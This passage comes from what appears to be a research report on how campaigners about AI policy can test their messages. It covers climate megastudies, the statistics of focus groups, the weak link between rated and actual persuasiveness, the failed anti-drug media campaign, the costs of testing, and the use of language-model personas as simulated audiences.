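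The third study, by Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), focused on climate advocacy, such as attending demonstrations, donating and writing to representatives. It was published in PNAS Nexus as *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*.

| Megastudy | People | Messages | Effect on opinion | Effect on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
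| *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* | Over 59,000 in 63 countries | 11 | 2.3% at most for belief and 2.6% for policy support | Up to 12.1% more willing to share information, but no gain in tree planting |
| Voelkel and colleagues | 13,544 Americans | 10 | Six messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 points | No increase in donations |
| Goldwert and colleagues | 31,324 Americans | 17 | Not the main subject | Up to 10 points more advocacy |

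In the first two megastudies, messages that changed opinions had little effect on actions that required money or effort. In the 63-country study, participants could do a tedious task to have real trees planted. No message made them do more of it, and several made them do less. An exercise meant to provoke negative emotions increased information sharing the most, but a campaign that had measured only sharing might have chosen it without noticing that it did not increase effort on the task.

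The gain of up to ten points in the PNAS Nexus study looks like an exception. The message that produced it was that collective action on the climate works and would make people happier, and participants received it through several activities. They answered questions about whether sharing videos, writing to officials, donating and marching help, and then saw "You are right!" or "Wrong!" They also watched a video about a march, and recalled or imagined making friends through climate action. The researchers then measured their willingness to take much the same actions the questions had covered. Some participants may have given the answer they had just learned was correct.

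That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the measures was a letter to a representative, which the researchers delivered. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If the 17 messages and a control group had equal numbers, each would have had about 1,740 people, and a difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about three points. The supplement by Goldwert and Vlasceanu also includes a correction for the luck that can inflate the top message's result. But ten points is the largest gain on any measure, from the best of 17 messages, and a campaign that put one sentence from the exercise on a poster would probably gain far less.

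The exercise also worked best of all among Democrats. An appeal to keep America's landscapes pure and sacred did well too, including among Republicans. It asked people how sinful it would be to lose the national parks, and showed them burning sequoias and polluted air over the Great Smoky Mountains. But Voelkel's team found that persuasiveness varied little between the parties. Conservatives may respond to appeals to purity, but most climate messages don't seem to need a separate version for each party.

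A message's effect can also vary by country. In the 63-country study, telling people that scientists agree about climate change raised policy support in Romania and lowered it in Canada. With 11 messages in 63 countries, some differences like this will arise by chance. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) gives a steadier estimate of the consensus message's effect. Among 10,527 people, the message corrected beliefs about what scientists think by almost half a standard deviation, but only slightly increased people's own belief in climate change. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

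Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) report in *Reply to Loh and Ren* that by 2025, 73% of Americans believed climate change was happening and about 14% denied it. They argue that a campaign may now gain more by getting believers to act than by persuading everyone else.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

Campaigners on AI are in a similar position, since many people worry about the technology but few rank it as their top concern. The climate results suggest that a good message would probably move opinion by a few points and action by less. Some AI messages have done better so far. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment moved belief by about 7% of the scale. People have heard arguments about the climate for decades, and their views about AI may have been less settled in early 2024. If so, the effects of AI messages will probably shrink as the arguments become familiar.

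Neither side can count on the public agreeing with it once people know more. Learning made the British groups more worried about GM food, and it divided Americans over nanotechnology. In MORI's survey, 34% saw no benefit to themselves from GM food, so they could oppose it without giving anything up. Someone who uses a chatbot every day would lose something if it disappeared. They also learn about AI by using it and can check some claims against that experience, as some participants did when they told Engagious that AI wasn't making them dumber. But people learn very little from everyday use about whether a more powerful system might escape its developers' control. For that they depend on second-hand accounts, as the GM groups did.

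The lesson about first frames applies only to topics that people have not yet formed an impression of. Most people already have an impression of AI in general, but they may not have one of compulsory incident reporting or of limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A group that wants a law on either has some reason to explain the proposal before its opponents do, and to warn people what those opponents are likely to say.

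The consensus message is harder to use for AI. In climate campaigns, it works by correcting people's underestimate of how much climate scientists agree. AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so a campaign that claimed a consensus on it would mislead people. A campaign could report agreement on a narrower point, such as whether companies should test models before releasing them, if a survey of researchers found it. Even then, the 27-country results suggest that people would learn what experts think without changing their own minds much.

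Concern about AI still crosses party lines, as concern about nanotechnology may have done before people were given a reason to take sides. Before testing AI messages, researchers could ask about participants' values and state which groups they will compare. They would then notice if a message was beginning to divide people, even if its average effect looked good.

The time such a study takes is a bigger obstacle. Voelkel's team had their plan accepted in August 2023 and published the results in February 2026. A ranking of climate messages probably didn't change much in that time, but a ranking of AI messages that took as long would predate the Hugging Face incident, which horrified many of Engagious' participants. A campaign could still copy the design on a smaller scale, with four or five messages and a control group, and repeat the test after any event that gets as much attention.

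## How well small panels predict effects on the public

A campaign that can't wait two years for a megastudy will probably rely on a few focus groups, a ranking survey and its consultants' judgement. But the participants may not think like the public, may influence one another, and may misjudge what persuades them. The consultants who interpret the results may be wrong too.

### What 32 people can tell a campaign

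Suppose a campaign holds four focus groups of eight people, and 16 of the 32 participants support compulsory safety checks on AI. If they were a random sample of the public and answered independently, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32) ≈ 0.17

That is 17 percentage points either way, so public support could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

But people in a focus group hear each other's answers before giving their own. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

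design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, m is the number of people in each group, and r is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + 7 × 0.3, or 3.1, so the 32 participants provide as much information as about ten people interviewed separately. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.1, to about 30 points, so public support could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. With a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about 23 points. If everybody agreed with the first speaker in their group, the correlation would be 1 and the campaign would in effect have interviewed four people.

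Holding more groups reduces the error slowly. With a correlation of 0.3, a campaign would need about 1,190 people in roughly 150 groups to cut the margin to five points, while a survey of people who never met would need about 385. Smaller groups help a little. Splitting the same 32 people into eight groups of four would lower the margin from about 30 points to 24, if the correlation stayed at 0.3.

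These margins cover only chance variation in random sampling, and recruiters don't choose people at random. Participants have to be free for two hours, want the fee and be willing to discuss politics with strangers. Having more volunteers doesn't remove this bias, as the feedback forms in the British debate on GM crops showed.

### What happens when people talk

Part of the correlation comes from conformity. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people who did the task alone hardly ever made a mistake. Participants conformed much less when they could write their answer privately or when one of the actors answered correctly.

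Judging whether AI might escape human control is harder than comparing the lengths of lines, so people in a focus group have more reason to trust the others' answers. But focus groups are rarely unanimous and a good moderator invites disagreement, so a campaign can't use Asch's figure of a third to estimate how many of its participants are conforming. The Reagan–Mondale debate experiment, which used a fake line showing audience reactions, is closer to a message test, and people's ratings of the candidates shifted a lot.

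Discussion can also make people who agree with each other more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie held separate discussions for residents of Boulder, Colorado, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. The groups talked about climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals' private answers became more liberal and the conservatives' became more conservative. Engagious also sorted its participants by ideology, so what they said late in a session may partly reflect an hour spent with people who shared their politics. Their dial ratings are less likely to be affected if participants gave them before the discussion.

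Some people also talk more than others. If one man speaks for 30 of the 80 minutes of discussion, the other seven people get about seven minutes each. An analyst who counts remarks may then conclude that distrust of regulators was the group's most common theme, when most of those remarks came from him. Counting the people who raised a point helps, though some may have kept quiet because he had already made it or because they didn't want to argue with him.

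People who attend groups regularly for the money may have learned which answers get them through the screening questions, and may discuss an advertisement as if they worked in advertising. A regular might say that a message about AI "needs a stronger call to action" without revealing whether it worried her. Recruiters try to turn such people away, but often have to take a candidate's word for how many groups she has attended.

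### Can people tell what persuades them?

Ranking surveys avoid the effects of discussion and can include a thousand people. But they still ask people which messages are persuasive, and people may not know. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages in which researchers had measured both how persuasive people thought each message was and how persuasive it actually was. The message people rated higher was the more persuasive one in 58% of the comparisons.

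O'Keefe's result was not significantly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. If the pairs were independent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 66%. Ratings may therefore have some use, but a campaign that uses them to choose between two messages should expect to pick the worse one about four times in ten.

Several researchers defended ratings in the same journal. Joseph Cappella argued that ratings are a reliable, valid and efficient measure. Davis and Duke pointed to the real-world success of public health campaigns. Noar, Barker and Yzer stressed that the studies O'Keefe combined differed in their designs and measures, and called for more research.

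The defenders also had evidence that ratings and persuasion go together. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 review by Dillard, Weber and Vail, found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of messages and their attitudes. In six studies of people who had seen anti-smoking messages, those who rated the messages as more effective were somewhat more likely to quit smoking later. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* found that data on messages that used fear fitted better with ratings leading to persuasion than the reverse.

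O'Keefe replied that such correlations compare people, while a campaign needs to compare messages. In an invented example of the difference, eight people are randomly assigned to read a message about either AI and jobs or AI and extinction. They then rate the message, followed by their support for AI regulation, each out of ten.

| Reader | Jobs: rating of the message | Jobs: support for regulation | Extinction: rating of the message | Extinction: support for regulation |
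|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Across the eight readers, the correlation between the two answers is 0.90, because people who liked their message also supported regulation. But the jobs message has the higher average rating, while readers of the extinction message are more supportive of regulation. A campaign that went by the ratings would therefore choose the message with less support for regulation among its readers. When O'Keefe calculated the correlation across messages rather than across people in 35 studies, the average was practically zero (−0.05).

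Ratings predict what people do but not which message works, perhaps because people who already intend to change find the messages more convincing. A smoker who has already set a date to quit will probably find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, and will probably quit, even if the advertisement has no effect on him. A study of 2,993 American teenagers, summarised in *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, fits this explanation. The teenagers rated anti-drug advertisements they had watched. Among those who had already used cannabis, the ones who liked the advertisements more used less of it over the next year. Among the others, liking the advertisements made no significant difference. Everyone watched some of the advertisements, so the study can't separate their effect from an existing wish to cut down.

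Likewise, people who already favour AI regulation will probably give high ratings to most messages that call for it. MaxDiff removes this distortion, but it doesn't help people judge what would change their minds. In AI Impacts' polls, the irrelevant text about music also did better when people rated it than when researchers compared people's answers before and after reading it.

Messages about COVID-19 had the same problem. In two preliminary tests described in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read one of four messages or nothing. All four messages made people more willing to follow health guidelines, compared with reading nothing, but across three studies none consistently beat a standard public health message. An appeal to reciprocity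 seemed to work in one study but not in a nearly identical study about two weeks later. The researchers think the first result may have been a false positive, or that Americans' views may have hardened between the studies.

Randomised tests that measure attitudes are a better guide than ratings, even though attitudes are self-reported too. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe's later review of 317 studies, found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A campaign can therefore often find out which of two messages is better without waiting to see who writes to Congress, although it won't learn how many people will write. There are also exceptions, such as the climate exercise that increased information sharing but not tree planting.

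### Do professionals know better?

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,524 political practitioners, who made 22,763 predictions about the effects of 172 written messages on 21 issues. The researchers used survey experiments to measure how much each message changed people's opinions. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, the practitioners barely beat chance and did no better than members of the public. Kalla concludes that people who write persuasive messages for a living have "fairly poor intuitions" about what will persuade.

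Professionals did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages about wearing masks would affect Democrats and Republicans. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and predictions correlated with the results. With only seven messages, though, one or two lucky guesses could make a group look skilled. All three groups also expected the messages to work better than they did. A campaign that overestimates effects in this way will recruit too few people for its experiment to detect them.

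General rules about messages may not help much either. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video advertisements and over 500,000 people. Research assistants recorded features such as each advertisement's tone, its messenger and whether it tried to make viewers angry or enthusiastic. The researchers checked whether these features predicted the advertisement's effect.

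Most features that seemed to help in one set of elections did not help in another. The most consistent result was that pushier advertisements did more to improve viewers' opinion of a candidate in both sets of 2020 elections, but this didn't hold for how viewers intended to vote.

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses. The average differences were small, and a choice that helped one message did not reliably help another. This is a reason to be wary of formulas for AI messages, including the victim stories and named culprits that did well in earlier tests. A campaign can use these formulas to write drafts, but it should still test the drafts.

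### An anti-drug campaign that pretesting didn't save

The US Congress provided over $1.2 billion for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. The campaign bought television, radio and print advertisements to discourage young people from using drugs, especially marijuana.

Researchers knew that some anti-drug advertisements might backfire. *Avoiding the Boomerang* (Fishbein, 2002) describes a test of 30 anti-drug advertisements. Fishbein's team showed sets of six to students in grades 5 to 12 and asked how effective each one was, while a control group watched a television programme unrelated to drugs. The study involved 3,608 students, according to the paper's abstract. They rated 16 of the advertisements significantly more effective than the programme and six significantly less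 effective. Fishbein advised pointing out the bad consequences of drug use instead of telling teenagers to "just say no".

The White House drug policy office (ONDCP), which ran the campaign, describes its own testing procedure in *Campaign Effectiveness*. It first showed rough versions of advertisements to focus groups in at least two parts of the country and produced only the most promising ones. About 300 members of the target audience then watched each finished television advertisement, and the office broadcast it only if viewers came away with stronger anti-drug beliefs or intentions than a control group. The page covers a later phase of the campaign, so some earlier advertisements may not have gone through such a strict test.

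By the spring of 2002 the evaluation's early results looked poor. Education Week (2002) reported that the office's director, John Walters, criticised the campaign in interviews but said it could still work if it aimed "focus-group-tested messages" at older teenagers. He liked a series of advertisements, first shown during the Super Bowl, that linked teenage drug use to terrorism. Later that year the campaign began to concentrate on the harms of marijuana.

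The full evaluation, *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008), covered both periods. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of young people in their homes four times between September 1999 and June 2004, with 8,117 in the first round and 5,126 in the last. Those who saw more of the campaign were no less likely to start using marijuana, and in some periods and subgroups they were slightly more likely to start. GAO found no evidence that the redirected campaign worked better than the original.

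An ordinary audience survey would have missed this failure, because young people remembered the advertisements, liked them and could identify their messages. Hornik told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2008) that 94% of young people reported seeing at least one anti-drug message a month.

One possible explanation is that the advertisements made drug use seem normal. Young people who saw more of them tended to think that more of their peers used marijuana. The official evaluation, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, suggests that the campaign may have led some young people to start using marijuana by giving them this belief. The campaign planned for young people to see about 2.5 advertisements a week, or 130 a year. A teenager who watches one advertisement in a test may just learn that marijuana is harmful, while one who keeps seeing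 them may conclude that everyone else is smoking it. Even a well-designed test of single advertisements can't detect an effect that comes from repetition.

The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that the campaign did no good. Nobody had randomly assigned young people to see more or fewer advertisements. The evaluators compared people who were similar in other respects, but those who noticed anti-drug advertisements more often may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as having friends who used drugs.

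The comparison could also have missed some benefits. Marijuana use among young people fell between 2002 and 2004, and almost all of them saw the campaign. If the campaign had changed attitudes throughout a school, students who saw few advertisements would have benefited too, and would have looked like those who saw many. But the fall might have had nothing to do with the campaign, as the drug policy office had accepted when it discussed earlier trends.

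The drug policy office disputed GAO's conclusions, while GAO considered the evaluation sound. Other researchers have judged the campaign more favorably. Scheier (2011) reports positive effects and calls the evaluations mixed. The office also cites independent studies of its later advertisements, including one that found that young people who remembered them were less likely to start using marijuana. Those studies also mostly compared people whose exposure to the campaign differed for reasons the researchers did not control.

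Pretested campaigns can succeed. The US Food and Drug Administration tested messages and draft advertisements for The Real Cost, an anti-smoking campaign for teenagers. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that the campaign was associated with about 348,000 fewer young people starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. That estimate doesn't come from a randomised experiment either. The two campaigns also differed in too many ways to show whether better testing explains their different results.

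A campaign about AI could repeat a mistake that the anti-drug advertisements may have made. Messages that warn parents about teenagers who confide in chatbots might persuade teenagers that all their classmates do so.

### From a survey to the public

A campaign can avoid all these problems by running a large randomised test, but the test shows only how the message affected people in a survey. The campaign still has to guess how the message will affect the public.

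The experiments analysed by Hewitt and colleagues tested real advertisements during elections. The control groups watched a public service video, for example about smoking or texting while driving. On average, an advertisement increased support for the campaign's candidate by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. It was common for an advertisement to be 50% more or less effective than the average. The researchers had access to every experiment of this kind that Swayable had run, so neither they nor the campaigns could leave out the failures. Four of the researchers have a financial interest in the company.

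Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found similarly small effects when they tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential election in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average advertisement shifted opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect varied little with who had paid for the advertisement, whether it attacked or praised someone, or which party the viewer supported.

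Messages about AI policy might have larger effects than these, because most people know less about incident reporting than about Donald Trump. The larger effects in 2018 and in the lower-level races of 2020 are consistent with this, since voters often know little about candidates for those offices. But in 2018 more people in the control groups skipped questions or said they had no opinion, which may have distorted the average.

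The effects are probably smaller outside surveys, because people at home can skip a video or look at their phones, while survey participants have to watch it. Suppose a video about AI safety checks raises the share who support them by four percentage points among survey participants. The campaign then shows it online, where three in ten people watch it properly and the rest are unaffected. The average effect falls to 1.2 points, and an experiment would need about 27,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. If half of that effect fades within a month, 0.6 points remain. Showing the video repeatedly could increase the effect, but repetition can also teach people something the campaign didn't intend, as in the anti-drug campaign.

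Political scientists have run field experiments, which measure how real campaigning affects people in everyday life, for two decades, and the results confirm that persuasion is hard. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, by Kalla and Broockman, draws on 49 of these experiments. The best estimate of the average effect of canvassing, mail and advertising on how people vote in a general election was zero. When campaigns contacted voters many months before an election, some changed their minds at first, but the effect faded. Only one published experiment had tested television advertisements for candidates, so these results mostly concern other forms of campaigning. Votes for a candidate are also harder to shift than opinions about an unfamiliar policy, because most voters already have a party.

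Even a small effect can be useful to a campaign if the survey correctly identified the best message. Campaigns assume that it did, and that all effects shrink in the same proportion outside the survey. Hewitt and colleagues make this assumption too, but say that as far as they know nobody has tested it. Some evidence suggests that rankings last for a while. When researchers retested advertisements about policies after six months, those that had done better the first time tended to do better again. Coppock and colleagues also tested seven advertisements at several points in the 2016 election and got similar results each time. But these were all survey experiments, so they don't show whether a ranking holds when people see the advertisements at home.

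Different rates of decay could reverse a ranking of messages. A frightening message might raise support for AI regulation by four points, with the effect halving every week, while a dull explanation raises it by two points, with the effect halving every four weeks. The frightening message would win any test that measures opinions immediately. The two would be level after about nine days, and after four weeks the explanation would still add one point and the frightening message a quarter of a point. Researchers know little about which kinds of message have longer-lasting effects, so a campaign that wants support to last until a vote in Congress should survey the same people again a few weeks later.

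Opponents will also be talking to the public. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of experiments, found that evidence a policy doesn't work reduces support about as much as evidence it works increases support. According to the review, existing studies can't show what happens in the real world, where people are likely to hear both. In AI Impacts' first poll, most people lowered their estimates of the risk after reading arguments together with counterarguments.

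A campaign can partly measure how its message holds up against opposition by randomly assigning people to four groups, which read its own message, the opposing message, both or neither. Suppose support for safety checks is 60% among those who read neither, 65% after the campaign's message and 54% after the opposing one. If the two effects added up, support among people who read both would be 59%. If it were 64% instead, the campaign's message would be more useful than it had seemed, because it would also reduce the effect of the opposing one. With a different message, support might be 67% among people who read it alone but only 55% among those who also read the opposing one. A campaign that expected a well-funded opponent would prefer the first message, though a test without the opposing message would have favoured the second.

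### What groups do well

Focus groups are much better at revealing that a misunderstanding exists. If one person in ten misunderstands a message in the same way, the chance that at least one of 32 independent participants will do so is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. Participants influence one another, which lowers that chance. If the 32 count as only about ten independent people, it falls to about two in three, and the person who misunderstands also has to say something that reveals it. Still, if even one participant explains that he thought "independent safety checks" meant checks by the AI companies themselves, the campaign can fix the wording without knowing how many other people would have made the same mistake.

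Focus group participants also give explanations that survey questions don't cover, as Diffusion's did for the message with the patriotic opening. If participants say they could just "pull the plug" on a dangerous AI, the campaign learns that its next draft has to address that belief, and can do so in words that people use.

A focus group might even have caught the problem that the anti-drug evaluators suspected, if the moderator had shown teenagers a month's worth of advertisements and then asked them to guess how many people their age used marijuana. A campaign about chatbots could ask teenagers how many of their classmates confide in a chatbot, before and after showing them all its advertisements in a row. If several teenagers raised their guesses, the campaign would have a good reason to test the whole set in a randomised experiment before broadcasting it.

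## What testing costs and whether simulated audiences can replace people

Two published budgets for testing messages about AI set aside more for the researcher's pay than for participants. Social Change Lab, which ran the British trial of AI harms, posted one of them in a bid on the funding site Manifund.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Lead researcher, six months full-time | $36,825 |
| Recruiting participants | $13,175 |
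| Workshop for campaigners | $1,500 |
| Conference fees and travel | $1,000 |
| Policy briefing | $250 |
| Total | $52,750 |

The salary also covers a study of earlier protest movements and interviews with 20 to 30 campaigners and funders, so a message test alone should cost less. The lab offered a smaller version for $25,000, with about 1,500 participants in either the United States or Britain.

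The bid is unclear about how many people the $13,175 would recruit. It lists about 1,600 participants "for both US & UK studies, each with 8 conditions". If 1,600 is the total, each person costs $8.23 and each group has only 100 people. If it is the number per country, the cost falls to $4.12 per person, with 200 in each group. The second reading is more likely, because the smaller version of the test would have 1,500 people in one country, and the first reading gives the full test only 800 per country. At these prices, the 3,467 people in the eventual British trial would have cost between $14,300 and $28,500.

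The other budget, for Manifund's *Common Signals*, is a request for $58,000 to test messages and messengers on about 2,000 Americans. About half would pay the part-time project lead, and a quarter would pay for the online panel, or roughly $7.25 per person. A one-person version would cost $12,000. An $85,000 version would add a dedicated analyst, a better sample and a parallel survey in Britain.

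Better samples cost more. Pew Research Center pays members of its randomly recruited panel $11 per survey on average, and gives $1 as an example of the pay for surveys that anyone can join. Neither figure includes the cost of recruiting participants. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article republished by AM 920 The Answer, puts the cost of a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people at tens of thousands of dollars, or tens of dollars per person.

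A cheap panel can also fail to save money, because some people who join surveys for the pay click at random or lie about who they are. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Atske, 2026) reports that removing them generally improves the data but that no single method reliably works. Suppose 30% of a panel answers at random, undetected. The message can affect only the other 70%, so a five-point effect shrinks to 3.5 points, and the test needs about twice as many people to detect it. At $4 a person, that panel is no cheaper than an $8 panel with only real respondents.

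### What a focus group costs

The National Academies' *Evaluating Traffic Safety Campaigns* (2025) advises planners to price staff hours at a "loaded" rate, which includes benefits and overheads, and then add the costs of recruitment, hosting and transcription. The table below prices four online groups of eight people, with two extra people invited to each. The first four rows use estimates from Usercall's *Focus Group Moderator Cost Per Session* and *Paid Focus Groups*. Usercall is a research company that argues against traditional focus groups, so it has a reason to make them look expensive. The cost of analysis is based on the weekly salary in Social Change Lab's bid.

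| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator, four sessions | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Discussion guide | $500 | $2,000 |
| Recruiting 40 people | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Payments to 40 people | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Three weeks of analysis | $4,250 | $4,250 |
| Total | $17,750 | $46,250 |

Each focus group costs between $4,400 and $11,600, before transcription and the video platform. In-person groups also need a venue. Campaigns can spend less, as Diffusion did by paying £50 per participant and using its lead author as moderator.

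Usercall's estimates look plausible when checked roughly against Canadian government contracts. The Government of Canada reports that it awarded or amended 104 contracts for custom opinion research in 2025–26, worth C$11.7 million, or about C$112,500 each, but these cover surveys as well as focus groups. The Strategic Counsel's *Continuous Qualitative Data Collection of Canadians’ Views* (2025) gives a price of C$1,629,482.60 for a programme of focus groups alone, under a contract that began in December 2022. The firm's 2024 report of the same title describes ten groups in July and August of that year, or five a month. If the firm kept that pace from January 2023 to October 2025, each group cost about C$9,600. If it skipped a third of the months, each cost about C$14,400.

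### When another group or a larger sample is worth it

The next table compares those four groups with a ranking survey the size of the Seismic Foundation's and a randomised four-message test that could detect two-point effects. The survey costs include the two possible prices in Social Change Lab's bid, plus two months of the researcher's time.

| Method | People | Total cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
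| Four focus groups | 32 | $17,750–$46,250 | $555–$1,445 |
| Ranking survey | 1,063 | $16,700–$21,000 | $16–$20 |
| Randomised test, four messages and a control group | 12,250 | $62,700–$113,100 | $5–$9 |

The randomised test costs the least per person but the most in total. A focus-group participant costs at least sixty times as much as someone in the randomised test. That is too much to pay to learn what share of the public supports safety checks, but it may be worth paying for an hour and a half of discussion in which participants can explain why "cannot control" sounds silly.

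In the Durham study of health discussions, the first three groups produced 84% of the themes and the next three added another 6%. At the prices above, those extra three groups would cost between $13,000 and $35,000. They would be poor value for a campaign that only wanted to hear more from the same kind of person, but a group of teenagers might be worth the money if all the earlier groups were adults.

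The value of adding participants to a randomised test depends on how much the campaign will spend afterwards. Suppose it has $1 million for advertising and two messages, one of which raises support by five points and the other by four. Choosing the better message is worth $250,000, because the weaker one would need that much more advertising to have the same effect. A coin toss has a 50% chance of picking the better message. With the 25-point standard deviation used earlier, a test of about 1,770 people raises that chance to 80%. The expected gain is 30% of $250,000, or $75,000, and the participants cost at most $14,600.

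Raising the chance from 80% to 90% takes about 2,340 more people, which would cost up to $19,200 and bring an expected gain of $25,000. Going from 90% to 95% takes another 2,660 people and would cost up to $21,900 for a gain of $12,500, so the campaign should probably stop at 90%. A campaign with only $20,000 to spend on advertising would gain $1,500 from the first test and would do better to use someone else's results.

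### How to build an audience out of a language model

These prices are the main reason to use a simulated audience, a set of language-model personas that answer in place of human participants. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024) gives other reasons. A campaign can ask a chatbot about something nobody has discussed before, ask follow-up questions, and simulate as many members of a small group as it likes.

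*Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of cultural tastes, shows the usual procedure. The researchers gave a language model the characteristics of each real survey respondent, told it to adopt that persona, and asked it the same multiple-choice questions the person had answered. They used three models, set so that answers could vary between runs, and collected 60 answers for each of 9,249 respondents, or 554,940 in all. Collecting this many answers makes the sampling error tiny but doesn't reduce errors in the model.

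To test the invented message about AI companies, a campaign might describe to the model a 58-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio who rarely uses AI. The model would respond to the message as she might, rating her support for compulsory safety checks from 0 to 100. The campaign would repeat this with a thousand other profiles, run every profile again with a text about gardening, and subtract the second average from the first.

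Checking the result requires running the same test on people. Suppose support among real participants is 61 without the message and 66 with it, while the personas average 78 and 88. The simulation greatly overestimates support for safety checks and doubles the effect of the message, but it correctly predicts that the message helps. If it also correctly predicts that a second message works less well, a campaign could still use it to choose between the two.

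### Predicting the results of experiments

In the 2024 paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 476 effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as human forecasters'.

The final paper, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in Nature and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between predicted and actual effects stayed high for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. But GPT-4 overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Combining its forecasts with people's worked better than using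 either alone.

The 70 experiments covered many subjects, and it may be fairly easy to tell a strong intervention on one subject from a weak one on another. A campaign has to rank similar messages about the same policy, which is harder. The paper's second collection, of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, is closer to that task. The correlations there were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A model with that accuracy could still be useful, since political practitioners barely beat chance at predicting which messages work.

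Simulations predict real behaviour much less accurately than survey answers. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested language models on two field experiments that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, in rural Ghana and in Sweden. Without data from the trials, the models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted effects varied erratically in size and direction. A campaign that wants people to write to their representatives should therefore be wary of a simulation that predicted survey answers well.

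A campaign can also use predictions to get more out of a human test, as *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* proposes. The basic calculation is:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among those surveyed

If the model overestimates support by ten points on average, the last term subtracts those ten points. How much this helps depends on how well the model predicts individuals' answers. With a correlation of 0.3 between predicted and real answers, the ideal version of the method reduces the number of people needed by 0.3², or 9%, which would save the campaign about $1,300 on a $14,600 sample. In Sweden, models trained on pilot data improved precision by up to 15%, but a simple statistical model using the same questions about vaccination did about as well. Asking people their opinion before they read the message may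 well save more money than simulating them.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also simulated discussion in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They used GPT-4o to repeat three foreign-policy experiments in which people had decided alone, in a group of equals, or as advisers to a leader. One experiment described the options in an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. In the group versions, the simulated and human effects were in the same direction in five of six comparisons.

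This evidence is encouraging but thin. Random guessing would get at least five of six right about one time in nine. The human experiments had also been published in 2022, and they concerned well-known biases that GPT-4o's training data probably covered. A new message about AI has no such literature. Zhu and colleagues recommend simulation only for choosing which treatments to test on human groups.

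### Too little variety and the wrong differences

Real people with the same age, sex and politics often disagree, and one person may give different answers on different days. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that a simulated persona's profile determines its answers too strongly. If 55 of 100 real Republican nurses support compulsory safety checks, 95 of 100 simulated ones might, which would leave hardly anyone for a message to persuade. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) calls this narrowing "variance collapse", and cites earlier research in which models' opinions clustered around those of younger, liberal people.

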